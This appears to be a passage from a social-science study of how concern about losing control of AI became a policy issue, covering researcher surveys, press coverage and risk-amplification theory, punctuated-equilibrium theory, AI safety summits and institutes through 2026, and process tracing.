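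### Who joined the debate after ChatGPT

Rauchfleisch and colleagues analyzed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users posted in its first two months. The tone became more critical, mainly because later participants were more skeptical, not because early enthusiasts turned against ChatGPT. People whose jobs involved programming or mathematics tended to join early and be positive, while those who wrote for a living joined later and were more doubtful.

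The new voices were not necessarily worried about losing control of machines either. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Three readers divided the articles among themselves and sorted them by the kind of risk that was central to the argument:

| Main authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
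|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

(The rows for the last two groups add up to slightly less than the totals that Bruinsma and colleagues give.)

The number of articles rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, but most of the increase concerned short-term risks such as biased systems. Articles about long-term risks, including threats to human existence, increased only modestly. Computer scientists wrote none of these. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of them, and all four by mathematicians came from the same person. This is a small sample from one country, and people who write opinion articles are not typical of their professions. Still, it helps correct the impression, given by the extinction statement, that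 the field was suddenly persuaded.

### What AI researchers said before and after

Repeated surveys are better evidence about the field. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The typical answer was that machines had an even chance of doing most human jobs by the 2040s, and that there was about a one in three chance this would turn out badly. But some of the groups came from conferences on general AI, whose participants were unusually interested in the subject.

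Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people and compares it with the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
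| Typical estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Typical opinion of the argument for an intelligence explosion | About even | About even | About even |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The expected date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Like Hinton, researchers mostly revised the date, and their estimates of the danger did not change.

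Most of the increase in support for safety research came between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when no single event caught the public's attention as AlphaGo or ChatGPT did. This looks more like the effect of accumulating evidence, or of safety research becoming normal, than of a focusing event. The survey can't distinguish between the first two explanations.

The dates also need caution. In 2023, the same survey's expected year for automating every occupation was 2116, nearly 70 years later than for automating every task, although the two questions mean almost the same thing. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. Each survey also had different respondents, and the 2023 survey added authors from four more publication venues, though their opinions were similar to the original group's.

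Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and those already worried about AI might have been more willing to respond. But the invitation did not mention risk, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a typical estimate of 5 percent. The first survey took place shortly after AlphaGo's victory, so there is no comparable survey from before the match. The results of a 2024 survey were still unpublished in October 2025.

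### Candidates from 2026

Some advocates now discuss "warning shots", events that do limited harm and persuade people to act before something worse happens. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post by supporters of a halt to the development of more capable AI, lists what such an event would need. Among other things, it should be sudden and unexpected, people should blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development instead of more, and somebody should have a policy ready. The post concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response.

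One reason AI milestones can fail to become focusing events is that people get used to gradual change. The post describes how armed robots have taken on more tasks in Ukraine, where unmanned machines captured a position without soldiers in April 2026. Each step received some coverage, but none became a turning point. It can also be unclear whether AI is to blame for an event. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but nobody has confirmed that AI contributed to it. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues against waiting for disasters because they will not win support by themselves.

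On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had helped each company find mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies did not identify the algorithms or explain how the attacks work, and said that there was no immediate threat to the public. The announcement meets more of Birkland's conditions than the earlier milestones do. It was sudden, it revealed a possible harm, and AI was undoubtedly involved. However, the companies had told the US government first, so officials and the public did not learn of the weaknesses at the same time.

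Cryptographers may be better prepared to use the announcement than people worried about AI. They already have newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, and have been asking organizations to adopt them for years. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect those standards. Officials could therefore treat the discovery as a reason to replace old encryption and leave the development of AI alone. Similarly, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, advocates of many existing proposals on aviation security cited the attacks to argue for them.

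It is too early to know whether that will happen, or whether the discovery will change AI researchers' opinions about losing control of their systems. The discovery is evidence about what the models can do, but it is only weak evidence about whether they will obey. Nobody can judge its effect on the agenda by Birkland's two-year measure before the end of 2028.

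## How the press and famous people muted or amplified the warnings

Researchers can judge a new AI result for themselves, but most other people, including most legislators and donors, learn about AI from the news. Journalists choose which warnings to report and whom to quote. In 2014 the people they quoted most about AI risk included the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla.

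### The social amplification of risk

In the 1980s, risk researchers wanted to know why people react strongly to some dangers that technical experts consider minor and weakly to others that experts consider serious. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, borrowed an answer from communications theory. News of a danger is a signal that passes through "stations" such as scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station drops parts of the signal, adds others and sends on a new version. This process can strengthen the signal (amplification) or weaken it (attenuation).

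A signal tends to get stronger when there is a lot of it, experts dispute the facts, the reports are dramatic, or the words call up frightening images. The source matters too. Kasperson and colleagues thought people would pay more attention to a group of Nobel laureates than to a press release from the nuclear industry, and that a prestigious source could make up for trivial content, at least for a while.

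People then act on what they have heard, and the consequences of their actions spread. For example, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25 percent.

A risk is attenuated when people worry about it less than the evidence warrants, as with radon in homes and driving without seat belts. Attenuation can start with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because people were worried about them, although it knew leaded gasoline also released the chemical into the air. Reporters and politicians therefore heard about tainted food but not about the air.

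### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is the main example in the 1988 article. Part of the reactor's core melted, but so little radioactivity escaped that Kasperson and colleagues thought deaths from it unlikely.

Several things amplified the warnings during the Three Mile Island accident. People already associated nuclear power with mushroom clouds. Officials disagreed about whether a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode. Reporters passed on the warning that it might blow the head off the reactor within two days, and well over 100,000 people left the area. The sociologist Allan Mazur later argued that the quantity of coverage had itself shaped the issue.

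The accident also had what Kasperson and colleagues called high signal value. A train wreck can kill many people without causing much wider alarm because people understand trains, but a small reactor accident may suggest that the managers don't understand their own system and that something worse is coming.

The accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and more public opposition to nuclear power. It may even have increased the physical danger, because operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest phases of operation.

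Experts could compare the reaction to Three Mile Island with a reasonable estimate of the physical harm, but nobody has such an estimate for AI risk.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

The best evidence of how the press treated AI before 2014 is a study of one newspaper. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and 2016. (Horvitz had chaired the AAAI panel of 2009.) They extracted the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to rate how relevant each one was to AI and how optimistic it was. The raters also marked any hopes or fears the paragraph expressed from a list, which included the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

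A paragraph counted as expressing a fear if at least one of its three readers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two readers to agree removed the errors but also lost about 40 percent of the correct labels. Fast and Horvitz kept the looser rule because some fears rarely appeared.

The study found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles a year. Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Coverage of AI fell after the AI winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. By 2016 the share of all articles that discussed AI was more than four times what it had been in 2009, according to Fast's summary of the study on HackerNoon,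 *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in the last years of the period as in the 1980s. A program trained on the readers' labels found a similar trend in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015.

Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts for the years before 1986. Of the abstracts from between 1956 and 1986, 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. In the 1950s "robot" usually meant a guided missile, and in the next two decades it often meant a spacecraft.

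The counts are strong evidence that the warnings of Wiener and Good rarely reached ordinary readers, though one newspaper can't represent the whole press and the Reddit data cover only five years.

### Who did the muting?

The counts do not show where the warnings weakened, but it probably happened first among the experts, as with the fumigant. Journalists did sometimes stop a warning, as when an editor at the same newspaper turned down Wiener's article in 1949. By the 1980s, however, researchers were giving journalists few warnings to publish or reject. Michie had been unable to get his colleagues to a second meeting, and in 1988 the newspaper's main worry about AI was that it had failed to live up to its promises.

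Journalists may have helped mute the warnings by treating the subject as entertainment. In Fast and Horvitz's data, the link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s. British tabloids were still making the connection in 2012, when some called the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge a center for Terminator studies (Nerlich 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). Nerlich searched British newspapers for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found about 200, the earliest from 2007. Her search would miss articles that described a machine takeover in other words, so it is a better guide to when the phrase appeared than to when the fear did.

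The AAAI panel's attempt to reassure the public may have had the opposite effect. It led to a front-page story in *The New York Times*, and coverage of AI started to climb later that year. Fast and Horvitz note that neural networks were also reviving then, and say the cause of the rise is unclear. Still, the episode fits the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark, cited by Kasperson and colleagues, that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

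### The warnings of 2014

On May 1, 2014, the British newspaper *The Independent* published an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was prompted by the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a scientist whose mind becomes part of a computer. Russell was the only AI researcher among the four; the others were physicists, and Wilczek had a Nobel Prize. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and more warnings followed.

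| 2014 | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| May | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | Dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history" |
| August | Elon Musk | AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
| October | Musk | AI is "our biggest existential threat", and developing it is like "summoning the demon" |
| December | Hawking | Full AI "could spell the end of the human race" |

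The first of these shows how a station changes a signal. Four people had made an argument, but within days the *Huffington Post* ran a story under the headline "Stephen Hawking Is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence", which named only Hawking and presented the argument as his fear.

*The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) applies the framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. The idea that AI was dangerous became closely associated with existential risk after the last quarter of 2014. The study attributes this change to experts speaking in public rather than to any disaster. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the signal began with an accident.

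The warnings also had ripple effects. In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million for safety research. That December, Musk, Peter Thiel and others announced OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges, and the *Financial Times* account that Nerlich quotes connects its founding to their worries about AI. OpenAI later built some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

Some people who shared the concern disliked the coverage. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the former Singularity Institute, tried to correct it in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that the case for concern did not assume human-level AI was coming soon, and that nobody serious expected a machine to "wake up" and turn malicious. The danger he described was closer to Bostrom's paperclip machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that humanlike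 descriptions of AI may make such speculative minds easier to picture, but says that researchers have not yet established how much this affects public debate.

### Did the famous people know enough?

The social scientist Vassilis Galanos thinks the wrong people were speaking about AI, and in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019) calls them "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. Galanos compiled a chronology of their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced the statements' influence on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The study found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and Galanos recommends including them in policymaking.

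The influence on governments is more plausible if it means that officials felt they had to respond. The Obama administration's main report on AI, in October 2016, discussed superintelligence but concluded that the long-term concern should have little effect on current policy. Schiff studied American strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that the warnings of Hawking and Musk hardly appeared in them. Neither result rules out an influence, but both suggest it was small in Washington.

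One objection to the claim that AI experts were absent is that Russell helped write the article that started the run of warnings, and many AI researchers signed the open letter of January 2015. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and referred readers to a list of prominent AI researchers who took the risk seriously. If she was right, experts were available but reporters preferred to cover celebrities.

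But that list included only researchers who had spoken strongly about superintelligence or extreme risk, so it can't show how common their opinion was. In the survey of the most cited AI researchers that Bostrom helped run, respondents gave an average probability of 8 percent to an "existential catastrophe" and 40 percent to an outcome that was good on balance. Most of them would probably not have talked about summoning demons, though 8 percent is a high probability for the end of humanity. Russell's participation therefore shows that at least one expert was involved, but the loudest voices may still have been unrepresentative.

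It is also unclear who the experts are. Someone who builds image-recognition systems knows much more about them than Hawking did, but has no special training in forecasting what machines will do in fifty years. Muehlhauser made this point about AI scientists in 2014. Physicists have no such training either, but the point weakens the assumption that hearing from more AI researchers would have settled the matter.

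Since 2023 the complaint about missing experts has been harder to sustain, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined those giving warnings. In October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the European Commission's working groups on rules for general-purpose AI.

### Too loud compared with what?

Calling a risk "amplified" seems to imply that it gets more attention than it deserves, which requires knowing how much it deserves. The sociologist Arie Rip raised this problem in 1988, in a reply to the original article, and the James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* develops it. The framework has no scale or midpoint between amplification and attenuation, so the words usually just express the speaker's opinion. People call a risk amplified to discredit those who worry about it, and attenuated to get it more attention.

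Kasperson and colleagues tried to avoid this by denying that there is any "true" or "distorted" risk. Yet they set out to explain why dangers that experts assess as minor cause strong reactions, so they still used the experts' assessment as the standard of comparison.

There is no agreed assessment of AI risk to compare the coverage with. The press greatly exaggerated the danger in 2014 if LeCun is right that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, but even that coverage understated it if Hinton's much higher estimate is right. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, and the review excluded books and blogs, where much of the debate has taken place.

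### Counting signals

The framework is still useful if "amplified" means only that a signal became stronger than before, or stronger than signals about other risks. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, applied this definition to 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021. They searched for general words such as "harm" and "uncertainty" instead of the name of one danger, sorted the articles into seven categories, and found 14 events that stood out from the usual risk news in their category. They also found that COVID-19 weakened coverage of other risks, as competition for limited space would predict. This method can identify unusually heavy coverage, but not whether the coverage was justified.

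Mentions of losing control of AI were rare in *The New York Times* for decades and became more common after 2009. AI became more strongly associated with existential risk in late 2014, after statements by famous people and without a disaster. These findings would hold whether or not the danger was real.

Press coverage and famous people help explain the timing of public attention and some of the funding, but they explain much less of the long delay inside computer science. Researchers did not depend on newspapers to hear about the problem, since both Michie's group and the AAAI panel had Good's article. Selman credited progress in machine perception with changing his colleagues' minds, and that progress was under way before Hawking or Musk issued their warnings.

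Journalists also differ on which AI risks they emphasize. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and found that priorities differed from country to country. Within the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets emphasized different risks and described them in politicized language. An official who used the news to judge which AI risks matter most would get a different answer depending on which newspapers they read.

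## New descriptions of the problem and new institutions to handle it

Newspapers that emphasize different AI risks lead readers to expect different people to deal with them. Readers who think of AI risk as a software fault will expect engineers to fix it, while those who think of it as a weapon will expect a defense ministry to handle it. This connection between how people describe a problem and whom they expect to handle it is central to *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. The book tries to explain why a policy can stay much the same for decades and then change completely within a few years.

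### Long stability and sudden change

Baumgartner and Jones call the general understanding of a policy its image, which combines facts with emotional appeals. A venue is an institution with authority to decide the policy, such as a regulator, a court or a congressional committee. A small group of specialists has a policy monopoly when it controls the venue and most people accept an image that justifies leaving the matter to the group.

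Monopolies can last because attention is limited. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that Congress and the president can deal with just a few issues at a time, so the government can handle thousands at once only by leaving each to its own specialists. Cairney (2011) adds in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* that specialists discourage outsiders by presenting their subject as dull, technical or already solved.

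Groups that have no say in the monopoly's decisions can promote a different image and take their case to a friendlier venue. If a court or committee takes it up, the new image gains authority and attracts more people, who may bring in further venues. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping grains of sand onto a pile. Most grains cause a small slide or none, but occasionally one that is no different from the others sets off a huge slide. A major policy change therefore doesn't require a major event, whereas in Birkland's theory it does. Baumgartner and Jones named their theory "punctuated equilibrium", after the biological theory that species hardly change for long periods and then change in bursts.

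### American nuclear power

Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. After the Second World War, the government promoted it as a source of cheap electricity, jobs and cleaner air. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, made most of the decisions with private companies and a few congressional committees. The public took little notice.

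In the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists began to question the safety of reactors at public hearings on reactor licenses. During the 1970s, negative articles about nuclear power began to outnumber positive ones, and more committees of Congress took an interest. Courts applied a 1969 environmental law to licenses the commission had already granted, and state and local governments used planning rules to delay construction. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new one. The Three Mile Island accident five years later reinforced the existing image of nuclear power as dangerous. No reactor that American utilities ordered after the mid-1970s came into service until 2023.

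In Cairney's account, the image started to change first, when experts disagreed among themselves and the press reported it. Opponents then found new venues, and each new venue made the negative image more credible. After that, it makes little sense to ask whether the image or the venues changed first.

### Measuring punctuation

If policies usually change a little and occasionally a lot, yearly changes in spending should not follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. There should be too many tiny changes and too many huge ones, and too few of moderate size. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Here are ten years of percentage changes in the budgets of two invented programs:

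| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady program | 8 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| Punctuated program | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 82 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The average change is 10 percent in both rows. A statistic called kurtosis shows the difference:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

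Here $x_i$ is the change in one year, $\bar{x}$ is the average change and $n$ is the number of years. Raising the differences to the fourth power gives extreme years much more weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The steady program has a kurtosis of 2.4 and the punctuated one has 8.1, which is about the maximum for ten numbers.

Baumgartner and colleagues examined inflation-adjusted budget changes in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Cairney reports that 75 of the roughly 3,300 yearly changes were increases of more than 160 percent, and says a normal distribution would produce only 15 to 20 outliers. The most common change was an increase of about 4 percent. Researchers have found similar distributions in Canada and several European countries.

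The theory predicts fat tails, but they can have other causes. A small program's budget can triple at little cost, whereas a pension system's can't. Combining many volatile small programs with a few stable large ones would produce fat tails even if the changes in each program followed a normal curve. So the budget data rule out the idea that all spending adjusts smoothly, but they don't show that new images and venues caused the jumps.

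### The images and venues of AI risk

Baumgartner and Jones's theory starts with a monopoly, but before 2023 no institution had authority over AI risk. The closest equivalent was leading AI researchers' influence over what their field took seriously. When the AAAI panel of 2009 wanted to tell the public that scientists were comfortable, it was acting roughly like Cairney's specialists. People who worried about the risk set up charities and institutes elsewhere, but these could only study the problem. In the table, "venue" therefore means the main place where people worked on AI risk, and the dates are approximate.

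| Period | Main image | Main venue | Which moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1999 | Rebellious robots | Films, essays and one meeting | Neither |
| 2000–2014 | The control problem | Charities and philosophy institutes | Venue in California, image at Oxford |
| 2015–2022 | Alignment and accidents | Machine learning conferences and companies | Image |
| 2023–2024 | Extinction, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Governments | Venue, by a few weeks |
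| 2025–2026 | National security | Government security bodies | Image in Britain, unclear in the United States |

The Singularity Institute existed before its founders saw superintelligence as a danger, so in California the institution came before the new description of the problem. At Oxford the description came first, since Bostrom was writing about existential risks before the Future of Humanity Institute opened.

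In computer science, too, the description of the problem changed before the institutions did. "Control" suggests restraining a hostile machine, while "alignment" suggests getting its goals right, which sounds more like ordinary engineering. In 2014 the former Singularity Institute called its research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The open letter of 2015 and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed, and safety workshops became a regular part of machine learning conferences only after that.

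Companies then broadened the meaning of "alignment". In January 2022 OpenAI described training its language models to follow users' instructions as "aligning" them. This training also made the models easier to sell. The word has since referred both to preventing an AI takeover and to making a chatbot helpful, so companies could adopt it without accepting everything Bostrom had meant by the control problem.

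### The summits and the institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce to help the country build and adopt safe AI. The statement on extinction came out on May 30, and on June 7 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Britain had set up the organization before the description of AI as an extinction risk became prominent, but that description probably influenced what the organization did. By comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, the statement also implied that governments, rather than computer science departments, should handle the risk.

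The countries at the Bletchley summit, including China and the United States, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not commit to any particular law. The British and American institutes could test models but had no power to stop a company from releasing one. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. That month Frazier (2024) observed in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan had expressed concerns that originated with the safety community. A bipartisan group of US senators had just included a section on AI's risks in a plan known mainly for promoting innovation. But Frazier thought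 that neither the 2023 letter calling for a pause nor any regulation had done much to slow the companies.

The image changed again in 2025. France called its February meeting the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration. A few days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

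The British institute kept its staff and budget when its image changed. In July 2025 it opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, so work on the older problem continued under the new name. Baumgartner and colleagues, like Downs, expect institutions to outlast the attention that created them. Still, a national security image fits some dangers better than others. It suits a foreign government that uses AI to attack a power grid, but not a machine that escapes its makers' control, which may involve no enemy.

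### Washington in 2026

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Twenty days later, after meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

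Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the task force's name doesn't refer specifically to Bostrom's superintelligence. The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and one of its aims is to prevent overregulation. It plans to consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

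The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the 120 days started with the announcement, its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

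So the US government created a new venue before it had settled on an image of the problem. This is easy when the task is to write a report. The choice of leaders is some evidence of what the administration thinks the problem is. A director of national intelligence will probably look for foreign threats, while the Federal Trade Commission deals with consumer protection and competition between companies. Neither is an obvious place for research on whether machines will obey people. The report could still recommend such research, but there is no good way to tell before it appears.

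### Does public attention lead Congress?

New images could reach governments from the public. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 through 2019, along with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times*. He used keyword lists to identify three images of AI, which he called frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

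In weeks when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about 22 percent more tweets on the subject. When congressional tweeting was one standard deviation higher, the public posted about 2 percent more. Because these estimates compare attention within the same week, they can't show whose attention rose first. Schiff also ran a model with time lags, in which public attention explained about 9 or 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress had no such influence on the public.

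When he examined the images separately, only public interest in innovation reliably predicted what Congress would talk about. But the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Lawmakers' interest in ethics therefore probably came mostly from other sources, such as experts or advocacy groups.

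The 22 percent increase amounted to only one or two extra tweets a week from the whole Congress, and people who use the hashtag #AI are unlikely to represent the public. More importantly, Schiff did not study AI risk as a separate image. He mentions in a footnote that an "AI safety" frame has become more popular since, citing the summits and the American institute as evidence. His study can therefore show that the public sometimes leads lawmakers on AI, but not that it led them on the danger of losing control.

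### Calling a change a punctuation afterwards

Researchers can easily call any fast change a punctuation once it has happened. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations", and that the theory became vaguer as they applied it more widely. *What is Known about Punctuated Equilibrium Theory?* (2018), a review of the empirical studies, found that researchers usually apply only parts of it. The history of AI risk given here also depends on choices made in hindsight. Someone who chose different dates, or counted workshops instead of institutes, could get a different answer about which side moved first.

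Supporters of the theory can fairly reply that the budget data could have shown smooth change and didn't, but this defends the general pattern and doesn't help explain a particular case. *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* is more specific, using data mining to link large changes in the US nuclear energy budget to the attention of Congress and the president. But nuclear power is the case that made the theory famous, so a harder test would use a policy whose history the researchers did not know.

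Another approach is to define a sudden rise in a topic before looking for one. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. It defines a "phase transition" as a topic staying marginal for years and then surging at several conferences within one to three years. Fewer than 340 papers a year had keywords containing "language model" through 2022, but there were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew smoothly from about 138 to about 1,202, only slightly faster than the total number of papers.

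Khanbayov and Kurban then tried to predict the surges. They flagged topics in 2022 that met four conditions:

- The topic was new, having reached three papers a year only within the last three years.
- Its number of papers had recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

A topic counted as having exploded if, in any year from 2023 to 2025, it had at least three times as many papers as in 2022.

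| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

About 27 percent of the flagged topics exploded, twice the 13.5 percent rate among all 223 topics. The method found 19 of the 30 explosions. The result is useful because the method could have failed, but the test was less strict than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban say they fixed the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after examining cases that included a topic that emerged in 2024. The total number of papers also more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the number of papers on a topic could triple while its share of the field grew by only about a third.

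The method looks for new topics, so it can't predict when a field will return to an old one. One of the explosions it missed was interpretability, which many safety researchers work on. Interpretability grew 4.4-fold, but it was too old to meet the first condition. AI risk would have been hard to flag for the same reason, since people had been writing about it for decades.

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that institutions differ in friction, meaning the difficulty of reaching and carrying out a decision, and that more friction leads to longer delays and larger sudden changes. In the United States, newspaper coverage and congressional hearings change more smoothly than laws and budgets. Researchers can take an interest in a problem on their own, whereas a government usually needs many people to agree before it can spend money. Applied to AI risk, the theory implies that opinion among researchers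 should change more gradually than government policy.

The evidence on AI risk roughly fits. In the surveys by AI Impacts, researchers' support for safety research grew without an obvious break, although three surveys are too few to rule one out. In Britain alone, government spending on AI risk rose from almost nothing to more than £100 million within a year. But the surge in papers on language models shows that a scientific field can also change suddenly, even though its members decide separately.

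## Testing the rival explanations against publication records and archives

At least six explanations for the change have come up so far: progress in AI, policy entrepreneurs, money, a community that formed online, warnings from famous people, and a new description of the problem. Each sounds convincing on its own because all six things happened within about 25 years. To compare them, a researcher has to work out what else should have happened if a given explanation is right, then look for it in the record.

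### Process tracing

Political scientists call this method process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the "systematic examination of diagnostic evidence", meaning evidence that helps to tell one explanation from another. The researcher stays within a single case, describes the situation at several moments, and follows the order in which things changed. Collier sorts evidence by whether an explanation needs it in order to survive, and whether it would be enough to establish the explanation. This gives four tests:

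| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | The explanation survives | The explanation fails |
| Smoking gun | Strong confirmation | Some doubt |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmation, and the rivals fail | The explanation fails |

Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse vanishes one night and its trainer is found dead. The stable dog doesn't bark, as it almost certainly would have at a stranger, so the theory that a stranger took the horse fails a hoop test. The silence doesn't identify the culprit, who could be anyone the dog knew.

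In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommended newer work that treats the tests as matters of degree and uses Bayes's rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence, if the explanation is true})}{P(\text{evidence, if it is false})}$$

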